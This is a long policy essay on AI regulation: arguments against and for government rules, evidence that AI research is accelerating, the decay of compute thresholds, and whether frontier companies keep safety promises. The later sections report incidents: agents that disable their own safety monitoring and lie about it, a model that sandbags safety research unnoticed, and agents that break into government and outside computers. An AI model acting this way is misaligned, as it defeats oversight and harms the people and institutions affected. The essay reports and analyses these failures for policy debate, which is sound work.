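*AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024) argues that governments have worse incentives than the companies they would regulate. Politicians gain little from preventing harm that would happen abroad or after they leave office. They gain more from military strength and from doing favours for well-organised groups. Governments regulated civilian nuclear power so heavily that it stagnated, but built enough nuclear weapons to threaten everyone.

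Tabarrok argues that good intentions don't stop regulation from backfiring. American environmentalists won a law in 1970 that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions. It now slows wind and solar farms, while some oil and gas projects are exempt. Laws won by AI safety campaigners might also work against their aims. When Sam Altman testified to the Senate in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted his warning that superhuman AI might threaten humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs.

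This favours leaving AI to companies only if their incentives are better than politicians'. In the discussion below the essay, Tabarrok argued that firms look further ahead than politicians because a firm's current value reflects its future earnings. A farmer about to retire won't exhaust the soil, since that would lower the price of the farm. But the price doesn't reflect damage to the neighbours. Similarly, a company's owners would bear little of the harm from the largest catastrophes, because they can lose no more than the company is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $100 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $1 trillion, but the owners' expected loss is only $10 billion.

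Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, replied that supporters of regulation know how often it goes wrong but expect unregulated development to go worse. He proposed that companies at least report what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could build very powerful AI in secret. A reporting requirement is harder to repurpose than a licensing system. But Richard Ngo, another AI researcher in the discussion, feared that strict regulation could lead to totalitarianism, or that governments would be worse at alignment than companies.

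Events since 2024 have partly contradicted Tabarrok, who wrote that no government was seriously considering regulating misalignment. California and New York now have laws that impose safety obligations on frontier developers, and both took effect in 2026. But the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits, which is the kind of behaviour he warned about. He would be more clearly wrong if governments passed a strict law that also covered their own military AI and the largest companies failed to weaken it.

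### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor offer the most developed alternative to strict regulation. They call AI a "normal technology" and compare it with electricity and the internet, which transformed the world over decades while people stayed in control. In their view, a more capable model gains power only after somebody turns it into a product and organisations change how they work. Electric power, for example, brought factories few benefits for almost 40 years, until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around it.

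They use the same reasoning to argue that a misaligned takeover is a "speculative" risk, meaning that more research might show the true risk to be zero. In their view, an organisation would not trust an AI with important decisions until the AI had done well on less important ones, so a system that pursued its instructions with no common sense would fail early. They consider deception, where a system behaves well only until it has power, an important engineering problem that developers can work on with AI's help.

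Narayanan and Kapoor therefore oppose nonproliferation, their term for limiting who can have powerful AI. If everyone depends on a few companies' models, one flaw can affect them all, and one leak or cheaper training method can defeat the policy. They would rather build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments would help schools, hospitals and power grids find weaknesses in their software, screen DNA orders, track dangerous materials, require transparency from developers and protect whistleblowers. These steps would help against attacks by people or misaligned AI systems, and people could support them without first agreeing on how likely a takeover is. More cautiously, Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend open model releases, which they admit could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

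Narayanan and Kapoor's view of takeover depends on organisations being slow to give AI power. That is least true of the frontier companies, where AI already writes most of the code, so a misaligned model could gain dangerous access there even if hospitals and factories were slow to adopt it. The essay also leaves out military AI, which matters a great deal for coups. A president who wanted loyal robots might deploy them before they had a long record of reliability. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would be seriously weakened if organisations began handing AI important decisions before it had proved itself, and they name the speed of adoption as something to watch.

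They also predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI clearly did much better at either task, that would undermine their broader claim that AI will not greatly surpass people who have AI to help them.

### What the "normal technology" authors say now

Kapoor and Narayanan have refined their position as AI has improved. In May 2026, the writer Derek Thompson agreed with them that AI's economic effects had so far been ordinary, but thought its new and unforeseen dangers justified extraordinary government action. They replied that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker can do harm without reorganising a company. In their view, the danger depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders. They accepted that restricting access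 to the most advanced systems might help in the short run. But open-weight models are only months behind, so Kapoor and Narayanan would use those months to strengthen defences.

They also explained why governments have done so little to build resilience. It requires legislatures to provide money and many agencies to work together, and they don't think the US federal government is good at either. So their alternative depends on some of the same institutions that Tabarrok distrusts. But it would not need one regulator to get everything right. For example, a hospital that repaired its software would be safer even if other hospitals did nothing.

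By July, Narayanan was saying that the whole framework holds unless there is a break with the past, perhaps through recursive self-improvement (*What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026). He takes that possibility seriously but doesn't think any single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. The condition makes the framework easier to test but less reassuring to people whose main worry is recursive self-improvement.

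In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation in November to study the question. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, and see a widening gap between tasks with easily checked answers, where progress has been rapid, and open-ended work. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote about their attempts at open-ended AI research. The rejections help show what those agents lacked, but automated research could greatly speed up AI development without producing a good paper from start to finish.

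Some critics accept the policy but reject the theory that AI is a normal technology. *AI is not normal technology* argues that AI may still differ from earlier technologies even if its effects are gradual at first, and that strong defences matter more if it does. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) distinguishes the direction of change from its speed. He thinks it would be wrong to dismiss the idea that AI will soon automate its own development and surpass people at nearly everything. Someone could agree about that direction and still expect it to take much longer. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their research tests regularly with newer models, and they would have reason to reconsider if reviewers accepted a run of papers from those tests.

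## Whether rules can keep pace with AI capabilities

Narayanan makes an exception for recursive self-improvement, so it matters how close AI is to improving itself. Regulators also need to know this, because a rule can be out of date before it takes effect. Until November 2026, outsiders had to judge the pace of AI development mostly from released models. They then got a better view from internal Anthropic and OpenAI figures, which suggest that development has sped up, though people disagree about how much and why.

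### Anthropic's doubled pace

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had staff working at Anthropic from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's staff found most informative, but METR could publish its main conclusions. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

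The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025, AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI's help with research, though it is far from certain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI still can't make major contributions to the most important parts of training without people, but researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life".

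Researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two to produce this, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability grows through both larger amounts of training compute and better algorithms. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, doubling the total means going from 1 + 1 to 1 + 3, so algorithms alone would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and Cotra assumes that this matters as much as their labour:

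pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough estimate is ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold. The two figures are close, but people are not very reliable judges of their own productivity, and another formula would give a different answer. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration causes further acceleration, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

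The doubling may instead have come from a one-off change, the introduction of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that progress at OpenAI also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced these models. Anthropic's progress did not speed up then, so the same change may have reached its models a year later. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that progress accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models on three of the four measures it examined. On those three, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models.

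METR accepts that other factors probably contributed to the jump in late 2025. Anthropic's unreleased models are some evidence of more than a one-off jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that the released models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, but thinks the unreleased ones rule that out. Progress in 2027 should help settle the question. If reasoning training explains the change, the pace should hold roughly steady at its new level, but if research by AI explains it, the pace should rise further.

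AECI provides little information about open-ended work, and METR is unsure how closely test scores track real-world usefulness. Anthropic's models are also getting close to full marks on more of the tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, also at METR, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. A law that relied on such tests would need a steady supply of harder ones.

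### OpenAI's loss curve and task figures

OpenAI published a different measure, the pretraining loss of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

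This doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast, because loss doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. Anyone tracking only loss would have missed most of the progress in those years.

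The sudden drop in 2026 may also partly reflect a backlog of research. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and benefited from two years of research at once. Progress of that kind would slow once the backlog ran out. Broader capability indices do not show the same break in trend. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. OpenAI also admits that the sample of code was small.

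OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied a lot by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex tasks in writing the code that runs finished models.

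These figures cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and people may delegate harder tasks as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. The figures also leave out the work of deciding what to study. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says that people still set the company's research priorities, and that overall progress will probably lag behind such measures because research has many bottlenecks. Task success could therefore double while the pace of AI development changes much less.

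### How a fixed compute threshold goes out of date

California and New York define a frontier model as one that takes more than 10^26 operations to train. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10^25 operations. Such thresholds are convenient because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts. But the danger comes from what a model can do, and better algorithms keep making models more capable for the same number of operations.

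Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, found that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is nearly a threefold gain each year. Ho and other researchers later put the gain at about sixfold a year, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). At that rate, after two years a developer could match a model that once took 10^26 operations with:

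10^26 ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 operations

The rate is very uncertain. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The table applies three rates to a model that takes 10^26 operations today. Its last column uses 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster that MIRI's agreement would leave unmonitored, and ignores their memory limits.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after two years | Time until 10^25 operations are enough | Time until 16 chips could train it within a year |
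|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years | 5.4 years |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months | 1.5 years |

Some leading models already fall below the American threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) adds that outside estimates had typically been too high. Neither state's definition of a frontier model covers these models. In California, a developer that has trained even one model above the threshold still has company-wide duties. But the duties for each new frontier model don't apply to a model below the threshold, however capable it is.

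Lowering the threshold to 10^25, as Anthropic proposes for federal testing, would cover many of these models. But if progress continues at sixfold a year, the new threshold would be as outdated in about 15 months as the old one is now. A very low threshold would eventually cover low-risk models from many small firms and universities. Exempting small developers helps, but only until one of them can build a dangerous model.

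Legislatures can't easily keep up with AI progress by repeatedly passing new computing-power thresholds. The EU's AI Act took over three years to pass, and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, expects it to be difficult to amend (*The closing window for AI governance*). At sixfold annual progress, the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 216 in three years.

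### What a waiting period would buy

Governments could limit the speed of development directly. Amodei's waiting period, for instance, would keep a new model out of AI research for its first 60 to 90 days. Researchers would keep using the older model, so they would lose only the new model's advantage over it during that time.

To illustrate how this adds up, suppose each generation of models takes six months' work at today's pace and, once researchers can use it, doubles their speed. The waiting period is two and a half months.

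| Generation | Finished without the rule | Finished with the rule | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Month 6 | Month 6 | None |
| Second | Month 9 | Month 10.25 | 1.25 months |
| Third | Month 10.5 | Month 13 | 2.5 months |
| Fourth | Month 11.25 | Month 14.5 | 3.25 months |

The rule has no effect at first, but the total delay eventually exceeds the waiting period. Each delayed model also delays the next one. The rule delays models most when they would otherwise arrive fastest, which is useful if the aim is to limit the speed of AI development.

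The AI Futures Project's much more detailed model shows a similar pattern. Lifland reports that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. If it kept that version in place throughout the period of rapid progress, the delays would be about two weeks for AI research and four weeks for white-collar work.

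In the model, Anthropic's six-week delay to its next pretraining run would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Research continues during the delay, so the run can use better algorithms when it starts. With rivals close behind, the delay could also cost Anthropic a good deal commercially.

These figures are medians of wide distributions and depend on the AI Futures Project's assumptions about how much AI speeds up its own development. The 60- to 90-day estimate also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's version applies only to "significantly" more capable models, so a company might make a series of small upgrades and use each one immediately.

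Regulators would also have to decide what counts as using a model to improve its successor. Amodei notes that companies have used AI for years to speed up calculations on their chips and to write code that filters training data. A ban on all such uses would disrupt ordinary engineering, but an exemption for routine work could cover much of the work the rule is meant to restrict, since a research programme consists largely of routine tasks.

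A two-month waiting period may still have a benefit that the modelled delay doesn't include. Testers could examine each model before it helped shape the next, and might find a hidden goal before it spread. But if aligning superintelligence takes many years of work, as Lifland believes, the waiting period would have to be far longer.

### Limits on research compute, loss and risk

Lifland would rather cap the computing power that a company spends on AI research. Cotra's formula suggests that cutting the computing power for experiments to a quarter of its present level would halve the pace of algorithmic progress, even with the same amount of labour. The cap would also limit how many AIs could do research at once, because they run on chips too. A company couldn't avoid the cap by dividing one large training run into many small experiments, because all of them would count.

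A fixed cap would become less restrictive over time, since a company could run more AI researchers on the same chips as models came to need less computing power. Inspectors would also need to distinguish research from customer service workloads, which may run in the same data centres. How a company divides its computing power is sensitive information. METR had planned to check Anthropic's split between safety and capabilities, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion.

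OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes limits based partly on loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Companies would agree on a series of levels, and each company would train a model past the next level only after its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Such limits have an advantage over training compute thresholds because better algorithms don't weaken them. A model that predicts text well enough reaches the limit however little computing power it used.

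Kaplan supports sharing the data but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Companies that had reached the limit would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. While held at the limit, they could also find better training methods, then advance quickly when it rose. Comparing losses between companies would be hard because models divide text into units in different ways and learn from different data. Regulators could test every model on the same secret sample of text, but they would have to keep it out of the training data.

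Amodei would instead block models whose safety and security lag behind their capabilities. In practice, a company would have to make a safety case, a structured argument that the model's risks are acceptably low. This kind of approval wouldn't rely on a fixed number that could go out of date. It could be quick when the evidence was good and very slow when it was poor.

Judging the argument is difficult. Lifland thinks governments should have the power to block dangerous training, but he also thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature for them to avoid contested judgments. Experts can disagree even with good access, as they did over Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had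 already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If specialists can't tell within a few months whether a model has crossed a threshold, an agency with a 30-day deadline will often have to decide under similar doubt.

For now, a cap on research compute looks easier to judge than a safety case and harder to evade than a limit on loss. Governments could use both the cap and safety cases, with the cap limiting the overall pace of AI progress and a safety case required for any particular model that looked dangerous.

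### Rules that adapt, and AI that helps overseers

Lawmakers can write rules that change without a new law. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can adjust the compute threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object. It can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on grounds such as test results or the number of users. California's approach is weaker because the legislature has to adopt any changes to the definitions, although a state agency must recommend updates every year from 2027.

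There is good evidence from other fields that rules can keep pace with change. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets its members tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new treaty. They first did this in 1990, when ozone damage looked worse than expected, and have done it several times since. But officials could measure those chemicals in tonnes, and manufacturers could develop substitutes. AI regulators have no equally good measure. An agency that can tighten a limit quickly can also usually loosen it just as quickly under pressure from companies or a president.

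AI might also help overseers work faster. OpenAI argued in September that a system able to do AI research could also do alignment research and help build defences. This is plausible because testing models and analysing their internal activity involve much of the same work as improving them. Cotra's tenfold speed-up, if it is real, might extend to some safety research. But companies would have to assign AI and computing power to safety research, and competition gives them a reason to use both elsewhere.

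There is limited direct evidence that AI speeds up oversight. METR used AI mostly for data analysis in its assessment of Anthropic, and finished in eleven weeks with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. That pace is encouraging for a small evaluator, but nobody knows how long the work would have taken without AI. OpenAI's 79% success rate at monitoring training runs doesn't show that agents can recognise a model hiding its goals. Overseers would also need tools that keep up with the most capable models, or they would fall behind, as they did in Engels, Baek and colleagues' games.

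Faster analysis doesn't speed up public consultation, court cases or votes. Suppose a rule setting a new limit takes twelve months, four for analysis and eight for consultation and approval. If AI makes the analysis ten times faster, the rule still takes 8.4 months. If legislators have already authorized an agency to adjust the limit within agreed bounds, most of those eight months are no longer needed, and the agency could use the same faster analysis to set a new limit in a few weeks.

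## Whether AI companies can be trusted to keep their promises

No government has yet imposed a waiting period or a cap on research compute. Most limits on how companies develop frontier AI are voluntary commitments, meaning published promises that no law requires a company to keep. Even a strict law would depend partly on the companies' honesty, because they produce much of the evidence that a regulator would read.

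Trusting a company can mean several things. A company might report its failures honestly but lack the skill to prevent them. It might be honest and skilled but break a promise once keeping it becomes expensive. New leaders or financial trouble could also change a company that behaves well today, so it matters whether anyone can make it keep its promises.

### Scores on earlier promises

In 2023, fifteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, for example, to test their models for dangerous abilities and to protect the model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. Two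 researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

"Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?" scored 16 companies on public evidence that they were keeping their commitments. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Meta scored 67% and Apple 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

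A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security methods private. Some high scores are also misleading. Many companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images because they don't make any. All 16 reported what their models can do, but they would have done that anyway to sell the models. The study therefore can't show how much the promises changed anyone's behaviour. Wang and colleagues also point out that the White House had set up no way to monitor the promises.

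Companies made a more demanding promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The first 16 signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company agreed to set thresholds at which it would consider risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below them. The companies were to publish these thresholds before another summit in France in early 2025.

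That February, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the 16 companies, including Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral, had not done everything they promised. The test was strict, since missing one part of the promise counted as falling short, but some companies had published nothing. Four more companies later signed, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve published policies among the twenty signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed Zhipu and Mistral among the companies without one.

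*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing policy on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have promised much more without inventing new commitments. The median score for measures against loss of control was only 6%. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. These scores rate the written policies, and a company's practice could be better or worse.

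The newest independent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators, public documents and a survey of the companies. The table gives the overall results and the grades in two areas. "Existential safety" covers preparation for catastrophic risks such as loss of control.

| Company | Overall score (out of 4.3) | Overall grade | Grade in December 2025 | Existential safety | Governance and accountability |
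|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D | C- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F | F |

The ranking is probably more reliable than the grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of the graders share its concerns. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral may have received low grades partly because they did not answer the survey. Mistral complained that the index penalises companies that release their weights and leave safety controls to their customers. The graders also considered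 nothing after June 3, so the grades leave out most of the important events of 2026.

### Do they tell the truth promptly?

OpenAI has disclosed a lot about its failures, but often late. By October 16, it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In June, one of its agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

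If OpenAI knew about the breach in June, it left a government unable for three months to investigate or repair its own system. If it found out only in September, it had failed for months to notice that its agent had broken into a government website.

Some of OpenAI's later disclosures are more encouraging. On October 20, it described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had no satisfying explanation. In November, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which showed that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work when it believed a task was safety research, and didn't tell anyone. OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed this. A company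 that cared only about its image would probably not have published that result.

Anthropic publishes more than its rivals, and the index gave it the highest grade for sharing information. But it has also described its own failures too favorably. After Claude hacked outsiders' computers, the company told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from that claim. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the claim among nine complaints by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, along with Amodei's reply, in which he agreed that Anthropic could have handled it better. METR has also said that Anthropic's August risk report understated how much its research was speeding up.

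The other companies reveal less. Google published the first safety documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after making the model available in March 2025. Meta's written whistleblowing policy is reasonable, but the Future of Life Institute criticises the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which stops people from speaking ill of it. In February 2025, xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, promised to tell law enforcement "immediately" about certain emergencies. Stelling and colleagues found that by August, its policy said only that it "may" do so.

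Counting incidents is a poor way to compare companies, because the company that discloses the most looks the worst. A fairer measure would be the time between discovering an incident and telling the people it affected. OpenAI can't yet be trusted to be prompt by that measure, and there is too little public information to calculate it for xAI or DeepSeek.

### Are they competent?

Some of the strongest doubts about competence come from inside the companies. In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. In internal tests, both companies have found these models hard to contain or control. Some insiders think they can fix the problem, while others want training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases.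 Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe.

The employees have seen the models, and their employers' own disclosures support their concerns, although employees can be wrong and worried ones may be more willing to talk to a journalist. OpenAI's monitors failed to detect a model quietly doing poor work, and its agents weakened the monitoring itself. These failures are serious because a company that plans to detect a misaligned model by monitoring it needs monitoring that works even when the model interferes with it.

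The companies do better against dangers they can define in advance. Amodei says Anthropic has seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of problems it found in alignment tests. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the leading open-weight model, made that model worse at hacking, though still far from harmless.

Mowshowitz writes that if safety mainly requires people who care and run a careful operation, Anthropic has some failings to correct but could plausibly succeed. If it requires scientific advances that nobody has made, he thinks careful operation won't be enough at any company. The companies' policies suggest that the missing science is a large part of the problem. Stelling and colleagues found that on loss of control, the policies mostly describe research the companies hope to do. METR's best guess is that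 Anthropic's July models posed a low risk, but mainly because of what the models couldn't yet do.

Other companies appear less prepared. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team. It also could not tell whether anyone at Google DeepMind can stop a release without the executives' agreement. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published no safety framework, and Z.ai and Alibaba defer to government guidance on the most extreme risks.

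### The promise to pause

The promise that would cost a frontier company the most money to keep is to stop development if it can't make its next model safe. Anthropic's original safety policy committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. In 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause regardless of whether other companies did. The Future of Life Institute says OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned such pledges, some by making them depend on what competitors do.

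Stelling and colleagues traced how Google DeepMind's policy changed. An earlier version set a precise warning level for AI that speeds up AI research, giving a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 pace as an example. The next version refers only to "substantially accelerating" progress. It also lets the company defend a release by arguing that the model adds little to the risk that competitors' models already create. If two companies have this kind of rule and measure themselves against each other, a lapse by one lowers the standard for both without either having to break its own policy.

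Companies have a reasonable argument for changing the pledges. A company that stops alone may only let a less careful rival take the lead, and a promise to stop only if others do is more honest than an unconditional promise it would break. Amodei defends Anthropic's change as necessary for flexibility, and the company published its reasons at length. Stelling and colleagues contrast Anthropic's explanation with the conduct of Google DeepMind and xAI, which weakened parts of their policies without a clear justification.

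But rivals were already racing when companies made these pledges in 2023 and 2024. Since then, the models have come close to the levels at which a pause might become necessary. People who relied on the original promises have good reason to discount the new ones. A conditional promise is also worth little now unless someone arranges for the other companies to stop too.

### Costly acts of restraint

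Several companies did give something up in 2026. How much this should increase anyone's trust depends on whether a less trustworthy company would have done the same. In terms of odds:

odds after the act = odds before × P(act if safety comes first) ÷ P(act if only appearances matter)

Suppose a company is equally likely to put safety first or to only want to look responsible. If 95% of companies that put safety first would publish a statement of principles, and so would 90% of the others, publishing one raises the probability that the company puts safety first only from 50% to 51%. If 60% of companies that put safety first would give up a large contract over a safety limit, and only 20% of the others would, giving up the contract raises the probability to 75%. These percentages are illustrative, but they show why it matters how much a company gives up. A company that only wants to look responsible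 is almost as likely as one that puts safety first to make a gesture that requires little sacrifice.

Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms is probably the best evidence that AI companies will keep their promises, because it was public and, by Anthropic's account, very expensive. But it concerned only two narrow limits. The Future of Life Institute points out that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all used to ban military applications and have gradually reversed those bans.

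In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that this was less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, when disappointing new investors could have been expensive. If Anthropic leads its nearest rival by three months, six weeks is half that lead. In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days, but better protection for the weights could still be valuable.

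Outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay set Anthropic back. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one commenter asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replies that somebody would expose such a blatant deception, which is plausible because many employees would know. An embedded evaluator with access to the training schedule could settle the question much more convincingly.

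Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This may well be a larger sacrifice than the training delay, because the company has already paid to develop the models and can't yet sell them widely. Customers can also see whether a new model has been released. But Anthropic can still use the models itself, so the pause does more to prevent misuse by outsiders than a loss of control inside the company.

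OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned October release. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) adds that the model had shown more deception and more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI gave up weeks of sales and had no new model to compete with its rivals' newer ones. The interruption was short, because OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

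OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold back the model. Businesses don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI was already dealing with publicity from its earlier incidents. The decision is good evidence that test results can lead OpenAI to stop a release, but weaker evidence that it would hold back a dangerous model that customers found reliable, such as one that did research extremely well while hiding its real goals.

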